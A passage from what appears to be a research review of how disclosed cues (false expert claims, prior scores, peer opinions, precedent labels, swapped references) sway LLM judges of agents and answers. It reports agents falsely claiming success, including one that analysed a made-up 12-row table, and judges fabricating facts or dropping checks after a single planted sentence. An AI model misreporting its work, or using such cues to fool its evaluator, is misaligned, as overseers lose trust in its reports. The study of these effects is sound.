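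The numbers from these human studies don't transfer to LLM judges either. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their 36% to correct even other clinical trials, because the bias varies so much. Human raters also bring different opinions to the task, as the students did with the hens, and some of their errors may cancel out. That is less likely when one model judges every run. And LLM judges differ widely from one another, as the two Claude models did in the experiment by Brown and colleagues.

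## Experiments on judges that inspect an agent's whole run

Brown and colleagues tested LLM judges with and without one false sentence about an earlier review, a design similar to a clinical trial with two assessors. The judges had tools, so they could check the sentence against the files or database the agent had left behind. The false sentence often influenced them even when their own checks contradicted it.

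### One false sentence

The experiment used about 980 runs from five datasets. Three come from AJ-Bench, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues. The agent reorganised files in 129 of these runs, worked on a PostgreSQL database in 83, and used the web to answer research questions in 156. For the file and database tasks, AJ-Bench replays the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final environment so that the judge can inspect it. Another 112 runs come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 500 come from SWE-bench Verified.

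Two of the four judges were Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The other two, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The paper's introduction and one appendix refer to Opus 4.6, but the methods, result tables, references and settings all list Opus 4.7, so the judge was almost certainly Opus 4.7.

Each judge received the full transcript, tools for inspecting the agent's work, and an instruction to investigate before answering. It judged every run three times without the false sentence, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. Brown and colleagues then added the sentence, which they call the cue, to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives first) and had each judge evaluate every run three more times.

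The cue always contradicted the judge's first verdict. If the judge had passed the run, the cue was a claim that a domain expert had reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed the run, the cue was a claim that the expert had found every requirement met.

To count harmful flips, the researchers also needed the true outcomes. They write that these came from deterministic verifiers, which is accurate for most of the data. The exception is the web-research answers, which Shi and colleagues had human annotators label against a rubric, so a "correct" verdict there means one that matched the annotators' label. Shi and colleagues also checked the verifier scripts' results on the file and database tasks by hand.

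### How many correct verdicts changed

The table gives the harmful flip rate for each judge and dataset.

| Dataset | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10% | 40% | 57% | 29% |
| Database | 26% | 48% | 77% | 48% |
| Web research | 27% | 36% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 18% | 39% | 33% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 37% | 12% | 36% |
| All runs together | 11% | 38% | 24% | 28% |

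The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" fits the pooled rate for Opus 4.7. The rates in some individual cells are much higher, but the 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks represents only 36 of 47 verdicts. SWE-bench Verified supplies more than half of all the correct verdicts, so it largely determines the rates in the bottom row.

A judge's accuracy on clean prompts did not predict how well it resisted the cue, and a developer who chose the most accurate judge would have chosen the one the cue affected most. Without the cue, the four judges were right on 70.5% to 76.3% of runs, and Opus 4.7 was the most accurate. If the cue appears only on runs that the judge would otherwise have got right, Opus 4.7 falls to last place with 47.0%, while Sonnet 4.6 comes first with 66.8%.

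The results give little support to Brown and colleagues' suggestion that judges may resist the cue better where the outcome is easy to verify, as with the executable tests in SWE-bench Verified. Pooled over the four judges, the cue overturned 48% of correct verdicts on the database tasks, where a query can settle most questions. On the web-research tasks, where evidence is often incomplete, it overturned 21%, about the same as on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers didn't measure verifiability directly, and the datasets differ in other ways, such as how many of the runs succeeded.

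Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent in the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench runs, so its low flip rates there may partly reflect a bias toward its own work.

In a version with a much weaker cue, an unnamed person who had "only skimmed this quickly" thought the agent might not have fully completed the task. This remark overturned 8% of correct verdicts across all runs, or 11% when every combination of judge and dataset is weighted equally. The expert's confident finding overturned 26% and 31%, respectively.

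Some of these changes may be noise, like the flips Li found with an unchanged prompt. A majority of three varies less than a single verdict, but if a judge is equally likely to answer PASS or FAIL on a borderline run, two majorities will still disagree half the time. Brown and colleagues don't report how often two sets of verdicts without the cue disagreed. Noise could therefore explain part of the skimmer's 8% and perhaps all of Sonnet 4.6's 3% on SWE-bench Verified, but it can't plausibly explain the 38% for Opus 4.7.

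### Which wording moves the judge

A pass/fail verdict is too coarse for comparing wordings, so Brown and colleagues switched to a finer task for this part. They gave Sonnet 4.6 a failed run and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and it marked each kind as present or absent. The cue named every error on the list.

They then measured what share of the errors left unmarked without the cue the judge marked because of it. Suppose the judge marks two of seven errors without the cue and five with it. The cue added three of the five unmarked errors, so the effect is 60%. An effect of 100% would mean the judge accepted everything the cue claimed.

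| Property | Version of the cue | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | An expert's review found these errors | 65% |
| | Treat the run as one in which an expert found these errors | 46% |
| | An expert flagged these errors, and someone should verify them | 22% |
| | An order to check for these errors | 24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
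| | Earlier LLM judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Placement | System prompt | 77% |
| | User message after the transcript | 66% |
| | One message in the agent's role, at the end | 43% |
| | Five such messages through the transcript | 34% |
| | Twenty-five such messages | 42% |

The largest difference in effect was between stating that the errors were there and asking the judge to look for them. Grammar mattered less, since an order to treat the errors as found still had about twice the effect of a request to check. A note that named an expert source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo text of equal length, so neither the extra text alone nor the mention of an expert explains the results.

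Even when the judge was only asked to check for an error, it marked more than a fifth of the remaining errors. This increase isn't necessarily bias, because a judge that looks for a particular error may find one it had missed. No verifier exists for these error types, so the experiment measures how far the judge moved toward the cue, but not whether the added marks were correct.

Text had the most effect on the judge when it was in the system prompt or the message that carries the transcript, which is where developers naturally put context about a run. Text in the agent's own role had roughly half the effect, and repeating it 25 times didn't make up the difference.

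This test covered only Sonnet 4.6, which had been the most resistant of the four judges on pass/fail verdicts. In this test, it accepted up to 80% of what it had previously left unmarked. The two percentages measure different things, but a judge that is hard to sway on whether a run succeeded can evidently still be swayed on what went wrong in it, so studies that use a judge to sort failures into types need their own test.

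### Cues toward failure were stronger

The pass/fail experiment also allows a comparison by the direction of the cue. The first column of figures below gives the share of correct PASS verdicts that a cue toward failure overturned, and the second gives the share of correct FAIL verdicts that a cue toward success overturned.

| Dataset | Cue toward failure | Cue toward success |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 18% |
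| Database | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily led to fail good work than to pass bad work. With SWE-bench Verified excluded, this was true of every judge. The rates without that dataset were 55% toward failure and 24% toward success for Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B, 33% and 10% for GPT-OSS-120B, and 29% and 12% for Sonnet 4.6.

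Brown and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the exception: the judges may have seen SWE-bench problems in training, and the runs often contain passing tests, which are hard to explain away. The comparison also calls for caution because the 36% rests on far fewer verdicts than the 21%. The published rates imply that about 19 in 20 of the judges' correct verdicts on this dataset were passes.

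In the invented example of the 1,000 runs, a sentence predicting success raised the false-pass rate from 10% to 25%, which means that it changed 17% of the correct FAIL verdicts. That is within the range measured in the experiment, where cues toward success changed between 5% and 36% of correct FAIL verdicts, depending on the dataset.

The asymmetry matters most for evaluations that look for misbehaviour, where a label such as "sabotage-trained" pushes the judge toward the unfavourable verdict. In the earlier example, where 2% of runs contained misbehaviour, the blind judge would correctly clear 970 of the 980 clean runs in every 1,000. If a label overturned 10% of those correct verdicts, it would add 97 false flags, almost five times the 20 real cases. Cues toward failure overturned the same share of Sonnet 4.6's correct passes across all five datasets, which was the lowest rate among the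 four judges.

This is an extrapolation, because the judges in the experiment decided whether a task was complete, not whether an agent had misbehaved. The expert also stated a verdict, which a condition label only implies. A real label could have a much smaller effect, but there is no reason to assume it has none.

### Over-trust, fabrication and stopping early

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips by what the judge did differently once the cue was there. They distinguish three mechanisms.

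In over-trust, the judge makes similar checks and finds the same facts with and without the cue, but the cue reverses its verdict. One agent had to identify five East Asian string instruments in the Metropolitan Museum's collection, and it called one a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. Sonnet 4.6, the judge, found both facts with and without the cue. It accepted the answer as close enough without the cue, but with the cue it called the identification incorrect and failed the run.

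In fabrication, which the paper calls hallucination, the judge invents a fact or a requirement. In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. The judge then wrote that the agent had worked in a backup directory, so the official check would probably look elsewhere and fail. But the directory the judge had inspected was the one under evaluation.

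A judge that stops early can miss the check that would expose a failure. One task asked for an analysis of a database of about 300,000 employees, but the agent analysed a 12-row table it had made up. Without a cue, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found that the agent had not used them, and scored the run 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a cue that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30, without counting the rows, and scored it 95. It had noticed the sample data but called this a minor concern.

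The researchers had a panel of Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick classify the flips. The panel received the cue, the true outcome, and the judge's work with and without the cue. The majority decided, and Opus 4.7 broke ties. The flips came from a fixed pool of 197 runs and included changes in scores for qualities such as completeness, as well as in pass/fail verdicts.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus 4.7's. The open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three mechanisms. On questions about task success, the panel attributed 46% of flips to over-trust and 33% to fabrication, while on open-ended qualities such as robustness, it attributed about two thirds to over-trust. A judge can lower a vague score by changing its interpretation, but it may have to invent something to fail a run that meets a clear criterion.

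The classification behind these percentages has obvious weaknesses. The panel's instructions began by announcing an audit for "cue-induced bias", so the panel was itself told what to expect. Its only options were the three mechanisms, so it couldn't answer that a flip was random or that the new reading was defensible. This matters in the huqin case, where one of the three verdicts without the cue was also a fail. Opus 4.7 was also classifying its own mistakes.

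A human check supports the main finding. Three annotators independently classified 97 harmful flips of task-success verdicts without seeing the panel's labels. All three agreed on 76% of the flips, and the majority vote attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to fabrication. The panel matched this vote 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. It diagnosed fabrication 26 times, against 9 for the human majority, so it probably overstates fabrication and understates over-trust. DeepSeek-R1 alone matched the human vote only 34% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among three options.

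That appendix gives 59 cases of over-trust in the human labels, but 73% of 97 is 71. The annotators also had to choose among the same three mechanisms, so their agreement is some evidence of how common each mechanism is, but not of whether the cue caused every flip.

The panel judged that in a third of the flips toward the truth, the cue had prompted a decisive check the judge had skipped before. In one, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the page with the list was blocked. Without a cue, the judge assumed the claim was plausible. When given the cue that the run had failed, it found an archived copy of the page, and the film wasn't on the list. In another 29% of the flips toward the truth, the judge simply adopted the cue's verdict, which happened to be right.

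### Does more investigation help?

Longer investigations went with fewer harmful flips for the two open-weight judges, but with more for the Claude judges. The correlation between the number of turns a judge took and whether its verdict flipped was −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B, compared with +0.21 for Opus 4.7 and +0.23 for Sonnet 4.6. The Claude results are surprising because more checks would be expected to reduce the influence of a false cue.

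The three mechanisms suggest an explanation. Another check would help a judge that fails by stopping early, but it adds little when a judge fails by over-trust, because that judge already has the right evidence. The check may also turn up a small defect that makes the expert's finding look reasonable. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder won't solve the problem.

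The data don't establish that longer investigations cause more flips. Each judge decided how many turns to take, and ambiguous runs probably take longer to investigate and are also easier to flip. That would produce a positive correlation even if every extra check helped. The correlations also pool five datasets with different flip rates and typical lengths. Two of the datasets had a soft limit of 40 tool calls, and the other three had no limit.

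Causation may even go the other way, with a conflict between the cue and the evidence leading the judge to investigate longer. In the migration case described earlier, the judge found clear evidence of success and then ran several more queries to reconcile it with the expert's claim. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying the limit on a judge's tool calls while keeping the cue the same. The correlations are weak in any case, since the number of turns accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the Claude judges' flips.

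### How far the flip rates generalise

The cue was blunt, and real disclosures are often subtler. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the hedged remark as partial evidence about milder wording. They also tested four prompt-level remedies, which reduced the harmful flips but did not eliminate them. They tested only four models as judges, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 may respond differently.

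A more important limit is that the cue always contradicted the judge's own verdict. This finds flips efficiently, but Opus 4.7 was right on 76% of runs without the cue, so the imaginary expert was right on only 24%. The judge could not know this from a single prompt. A domain expert's confident finding would normally deserve some weight, so part of the change in verdicts was a reasonable response to a false premise.

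A real reviewer who is right on 90% of runs would raise Opus 4.7's accuracy as a judge from 76% to 87%, which is still below her own. This estimate assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, and that the judge changes its verdict at the measured rates when she contradicts it and never when she agrees. She would wrongly contradict about 75 of its 747 correct verdicts, and 29 of those would flip. She would also rightly contradict about 209 of its 232 wrong verdicts, and 135 of those would flip.

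The flip rates therefore measure how strongly a judge responds to a contrary statement. The damage to a particular evaluation also depends on how often the disclosure is wrong and how often it contradicts the verdict the judge would have reached without it.

### The agent's own closing message

Agents usually end a run with a message about what they did, and they claim success in many of these messages. Li found that these messages did not mislead the judge on average, even though one sentence from an expert can overturn a third of a judge's correct verdicts.

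The randomized experiment used patches from 21 coding agents on 100 SWE-bench Verified issues, or 2,100 combinations of agent and issue. Each judge evaluated every patch under three conditions, in random order: the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own closing message, and, as a placebo, the patch with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

Li had predicted that the agent's own message would make judges accept more failed patches. On about 820 failed patches per judge, the acceptance rate changed as follows:

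| Judge | Change in false-pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

The agent's own message also had no more effect than the placebo, and neither detectably changed how often the judges accepted successful patches. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, and its incomplete results were similar. Averages can hide opposite effects on different agents, and there was some sign of this with Gemini, whose changes ranged from −20 to +11 points depending on the agent. Each of those estimates rests on few patches, though, and Li treats them as exploratory.

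The two studies measured influence on different scales, which accounts for part of the contrast. Li reports the net change over all failed patches, including patches the judge would have accepted anyway. In the main part of the study, the false-pass rate for a typical agent was about 66% with Gemini and GPT-5 mini and 40% with GPT-6 Sol. If similar rates held here, only the remaining 34% or 60% of failed patches could switch from rejected to accepted. The upper ends of the intervals would then correspond to a net change in about 3% to 6% of correct rejections, which is still well below the effect of the expert's statement on most datasets.

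The content of the messages probably explains more. The expert seemed independent and stated a verdict, and the cue appeared in the system prompt. An agent's closing message comes from an interested party, may only describe the changes, and in this experiment came after the patch. Brown and colleagues found that claims from less credible sources and text placed in the agent's role moved the judge less. If an agent reports success whether or not it succeeded, its report gives the judge little information, so the judge is right to discount it.

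The judging task also differed. The judges in this experiment had no tools and received only the issue and the patch, so they had no long transcript to reinterpret and no search to end early. Because the two studies used different judges and prompts, any of these differences could explain the gap between their results. Both results can be true, since a judge may defer to an outside expert and still be largely unaffected by an agent's summary of a patch it can read.

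Closing messages may matter more when the judge reads a whole conversation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have finished a task when the database showed otherwise. Judges scored conversations with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, whatever the true outcome. None of the five judge models, with any of the several prompts tested, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a judge correctly ranks a randomly chosen false success against a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

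The evidence about closing language is correlational, because Advani didn't assign confident endings at random. Conversations that end confidently may also look more successful from the start. A simple text classifier separated real from false successes almost as well without the closing message (0.924) as from the closing message alone (0.934), so the two groups differ elsewhere in the conversation too. When one of the judge prompts removed the closing message, the judges still didn't get above 0.65. The message may well influence a judge that reads the whole conversation, but it can't be the only reason these judges missed so many failures.

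## Experiments with disclosed scores, verdicts and reference answers

A judge that scores one short answer costs far less to run than one that investigates an agent's work, so researchers can repeat the same judgement hundreds of times while changing only one part of the prompt. They have tested the effect of disclosing earlier scores, other people's opinions, the outcomes of similar cases, and reference answers. All of these can change a verdict, but some move it away from what was disclosed, and judges sometimes don't follow a reference answer when they should.

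### A prior score below the pass mark

Many systems send a rejected draft back for revision and then ask a judge to score the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests how leaving the earlier score in the prompt affects the judge's scoring. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models scored the texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.

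Each judge scored each text under three conditions. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second prompt added a note that the text was a revision. The third included that note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score. Each combination ran 100 times at each of four temperatures (a setting for how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 attempted calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

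The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. A judge that scored only the text would therefore give the same average in every condition. The researchers kept the prior score below 4 because a draft that passes would not be scored again.

The table compares the full version with the baseline prompt.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in share passed |
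|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | no clear change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | no clear change |

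A small drop in scores can cause many texts to fail if they were just above the pass mark. Gemma 2 9B lowered its scores by less than a third as much as Llama 3.2 3B did, but it rejected more of the texts it would otherwise have passed.

The results are less certain than the number of calls suggests, because repeating calls makes the average for each text more precise but there were only 20 texts. The wide interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reflects how much its shift varied between them. The effect was much weaker on code reviews, averaging −0.05 across the judges, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other three kinds of text. The reason is unclear, since there were only five code reviews and the judges differed widely.

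Scores fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline score between 3.0 and 4.5, by 0.23 on average. This range excludes texts with baseline scores near 5, which could drop simply because they have more room to fall than to rise.

### Does a lower prior score have a larger effect?

The researchers tested whether GPT-4.1 simply averages a prior score with its own, using a creative-writing text that they chose for its large effect. The average score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with only the revision note, and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the score began with the digit 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and it made hardly any difference whether the prior was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. With simple averaging, a prior of 1.0 would have lowered the result much more than a prior of 3.9.

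They call this a threshold-like response, in which the presence of a low score matters more than how low it is. A slightly low score would then do about as much damage as a very low one. But the evidence is thin. Of three Llama models tested in the same way, only the smallest showed the pattern, and only partly.

GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary about relativity, which the researchers used to test two remedies, a warning and step-by-step reasoning. With the ordinary prompt, the score it gave rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, or nearly 0.8 between priors of 1.0 and 3.9. The same judge can therefore respond to the size of a prior score on one text but only to its presence on another.

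The design also can't isolate the effect of the number. The full version included an attempt number, and "attempt 4" implies that the draft has already failed several times. The revision note alone accounted for almost a third of the drop on the creative-writing text. The researchers suggest adding a condition with an irrelevant number in the same format, which would help separate these effects.

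The study could also show bias in only one direction, because the prior scores were all below 4 and the texts were of a quality that usually scores between 3 and 5. It did not include a weak text with a prior score of 4.8, which would be the more important test for a developer worried about inflated success rates.

### Wrong labels on real data

The researchers also used 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier based on Llama 3 8B had got 222 of them wrong and 219 right.

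GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 errors and corrected 48 of them when it didn't see the classifier's label. When the prompt included the wrong label, it corrected only 25. A prompt that mentioned a revision but gave no label led to about as many corrections as the baseline.

The researchers attached one of the two wrong labels at random to each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these messages correctly without the attached label, but it switched to the attached label on 17 of the 167 (10.18%) when the prompt included it. This harmful flip rate counts only changes to the disclosed answer.

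These results show that a wrong label lowers accuracy, but they don't show that hiding the classifier's real labels would improve accuracy overall. Without labels, GPT-4.1 got 215 of the 441 messages right, slightly fewer than the classifier it was reviewing. The experiment never included a correct earlier label, so it can't measure how often correct labels would have helped.

### Opinions that change both the answer and the rating

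When several agents discuss a question, the discussion may change both the final answer and how a judge rates it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated these effects. An agent answered a question, read the opinions of six named people, and answered again. The six were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer twice, once without the opinions and once with them.

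The experiment used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Four small open-weight models served as both agents and judges. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini also judged answers from one of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The opinions changed the agents' answers. On TruthfulQA, the agents' average support for the chosen wrong claim, as measured by a separate classifier, was 14% when they answered again without opinions, 33% after six wrong opinions, and 9% after six correct ones.

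To measure the effect on the judges, Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the ratings:

$$\mu = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, $\beta_j$ is how strict judge $j$ is, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A higher $\mu$ makes a higher rating more likely. The last term applies only when the judge sees the opinions. In that term, $d_i$ is +1 if the opinions are all correct, −1 if they are all wrong, and 0 if they are split. A positive $\gamma_j$ means correct opinions raise the rating of an unchanged answer and wrong ones lower it.

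The direction of the effect differed between judges. On TruthfulQA, $\gamma$ was +0.64 for Mistral 7B, so six correct opinions almost doubled the odds of a higher rating and six wrong ones almost halved them. It was negative for Gemma 2 9B (−0.33), Llama 3.1 8B (−0.24), GPT-5.4 mini (−0.17) and GPT-4o (−0.10). For Qwen2.5 7B, it was close to zero on TruthfulQA but clearly positive on the other two benchmarks.

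The measured harm that wrong opinions do to an agent therefore depends on the judge. If the judges see the opinions, Mistral 7B's scores make the harm look larger than it is, because the model also marks down answers that appear beside wrong opinions, while Gemma 2 9B's scores make it look smaller.

The sign of $\gamma$ doesn't show which judges relied on the opinions. A judge that relied on six people's wrong opinions would raise the rating of an agent that had adopted their claim and lower the rating of one that hadn't, so its average shift would depend on how many agents of each kind it rated. A value near zero doesn't prove that the opinions had no effect either, because the formula has no term for a judge that becomes stricter or more lenient whenever it sees any opinions.

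### Outcomes of similar cases

A judge prompt can also disclose how other cases turned out, for instance by including graded examples. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that decide refund and insurance requests under written rules. Like LLM judges, these models apply a stated criterion to a set of facts, though they don't grade another AI system's output.

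The main experiment used 65 requests under nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the game store Steam. Each was a close call that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four attempts and denied in others. The prompt also included three past cases, each a copy of the request with a few details changed. The researchers varied the facts and recorded outcomes of these cases separately, and kept the request and the rules the same.

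In one request, a customer had bought a cooperative game nine days earlier and played it for three hours, one hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund. An update had removed the cooperative mode. DeepSeek approved the refund in 0 of 6 attempts when the past cases were marked as denied, and in 6 of 6 when the same cases were marked as approved.

The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 requests. Without any past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

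| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from denied to approved raised approvals by 41.7 points on average. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect when no outcomes were shown, with approvals 26.2 points lower for past cases that deserved approval than for those that deserved denial. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the two effects were +32.7 and −21.0 points. On policies the researchers invented, recorded outcomes also shifted Claude Haiku 5.5's approvals by 30.9 points.

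Yao and colleagues suggest that a request looks weaker beside cases that clearly meet the rules. Three hours of play stand out more when the other customers all played for less than two. This comparison could be useful if it drew attention to a real defect in the request, but approvals should then drop mainly among requests that people would deny. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests and agreed on a decision for 39. The facts lowered approvals by 24.6 points among requests the annotators approved and by 23.3 points among those they denied. The sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the groups, but it shows that the comparison also pushed the model away from decisions people considered right.

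Accurate examples can bias a decision. When the recorded outcomes matched the facts, the approval rate was 44.1% with examples of approved cases and 28.7% with examples of denied ones, both below the 55.1% without examples. Checking that every graded example in a judge prompt is correct does not rule out this effect.

The outcomes of past cases mattered much less when those cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. In a direct comparison, the effect of the outcomes fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points, with an interval that reached zero, while the effect of the facts remained at −22.3 points. If LLM judges behave the same way, an earlier grade for another attempt at the same task influences them more than a graded example from a different task.

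These effects were measured on requests selected as close calls. On other requests, the recorded outcomes moved approvals by only 4.0 points, but that test used past cases based on a different request, which have a small effect anyway.

### Reference answers that the judge disbelieves

A correct reference answer can help a judge a great deal. In a test by Guerra and colleagues, the four open-weight judges gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 in 73.3% of cases without a reference and in 97.5% with one. This test was easy because the reference was identical to the answer being graded. In a harder test by Kumar and colleagues, where each question had a single correct answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right and on wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919.

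*Judging Against the Reference* tests whether judges still follow the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. In one example, the original reference is that Iceland is made up of a series of volcanoes, and the replacement is "glaciers". For each question, they wrote one answer that matches the original reference and one that matches the replacement. The judge's instructions define correctness by the reference in the prompt, so a judge given "glaciers" as the reference should pass "glaciers" and fail "volcanoes".

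Many of the 13 judges didn't do this. The table shows four of them on SciQ, a set of science questions. The replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another number or person.

| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with the false reference | Passes an answer that matches the false reference | Fails the true answer, as the false reference requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
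| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o usually rejected both answers, the true one because it didn't match the reference and the matching one because it was false. The small Qwen model usually accepted both. An average accuracy near 50% can therefore result from wrongly rejecting answers, which would lower an agent's reported score, or from wrongly accepting them, which would raise it.

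Further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the loss of accuracy. When the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question, the loss almost disappeared. It was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less sure about. The researchers also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o reasoned step by step and reached the wrong verdict, and in every one it had overridden the reference. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o noted that the reference was incorrect and failed the answer that matched it.

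If a false reference is a mistake in the dataset, a judge that ignores it may help the developer. Ignoring the reference is a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, or when the criterion is a deliberate choice. For example, a company might require its migration agent to reject any row with a two-digit year. A judge that treats such rows as harmless could pass a run that breaks the rule.

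GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so newer models may largely avoid this failure, at least on short factual questions. Some larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones from the same family, so size alone did not remove the problem.

Judges can also follow a reference too closely. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a false solution lowered every model's accuracy on structured physics questions. In the most extreme cases, all five models gave zero to a fully correct response because it differed from that solution. Correct reference summaries also led Kumar and colleagues' judge to reject accurate sentences. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.552 when a reference summary replaced the news article.

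### Too much deference and too little

A judge may give up a correct verdict because of an unsupported claim, yet refuse to apply a reference answer it has been told to use. One explanation is that judges treat both as evidence about what is true and weigh them against their prior knowledge. That knowledge includes who Mowgli's enemy is, so a judge rejects a reference that names someone else. It doesn't cover whether a draft deserves 4.0 or 4.5, or whether an expert found a defect in a long run, so a claim about either can change the verdict.

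It is reasonable for a judge to doubt a claim about how a run turned out, but not to doubt a criterion. On this account, a judge given a swapped reference answer errs by treating a criterion as a claim that might be false.

The explanation fits the smaller effect of false references on uncertain facts. It could also account for the physics results if the models were unsure of their own solutions, but the study doesn't establish that. It fits less well with the agent runs that Brown and colleagues studied, where judges reversed verdicts despite strong evidence from their own checks. A judge may also defer to a source just because it sounds authoritative.

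Four models served as judges in both the prior-score study and the swapped-reference study. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B gave lower ratings when shown prior scores, and their accuracy on SciQ fell by more than 40 points when they were given a random false reference. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B hardly reacted to prior scores but lost 48 and 60 points in the same reference test. The two properties need separate tests, because a judge chosen for ignoring disclosed scores could also ignore the reference answer it is supposed to grade against.

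### From short texts to long transcripts

In all of these experiments, the judge received a short text or a fact sheet, which it could read in full, and gave its verdict in a single call. A disclosure could change how it interpreted the evidence, but not which evidence it collected. A judge of an agent's run may have to find a few decisive lines among hundreds of steps, or choose which files to open. The judge that Brown and colleagues saw stop after 11 tool calls instead of 30 made an error that could not occur in a test with a three-sentence answer.

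The effect could be larger or smaller in long transcripts. A long transcript contains more facts that could contradict a false claim, but also more small defects that could make the claim look plausible. A prior score might also matter less if thousands of lines separated it from the verdict. Researchers could test the effect of length by keeping the disclosure fixed and adding irrelevant steps to the same transcript.

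Scoring a run step by step could also let an early error carry forward, because the judge's verdict on one step may remain in the prompt for the next. This could not happen in the experiment, where the prior scores were random and the texts were independent. In a real run, a judge that wrongly decided at step 5 that the agent had gone off track might read the following steps less charitably.

Opinions are also harder to remove from a transcript than from the material Guerra and colleagues gave their judge. They could hide the six opinions without removing anything the judge needed to assess the answer, and they leave the study of judges that read full discussions between agents to future work. In a run with several agents, one agent's message that "all tests pass" may be both an opinion about the outcome and the only record that anyone ran the tests. Hiding that message prevents the claim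 from influencing the judge but may also remove evidence.

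## Whether a judge's explanation shows the influence

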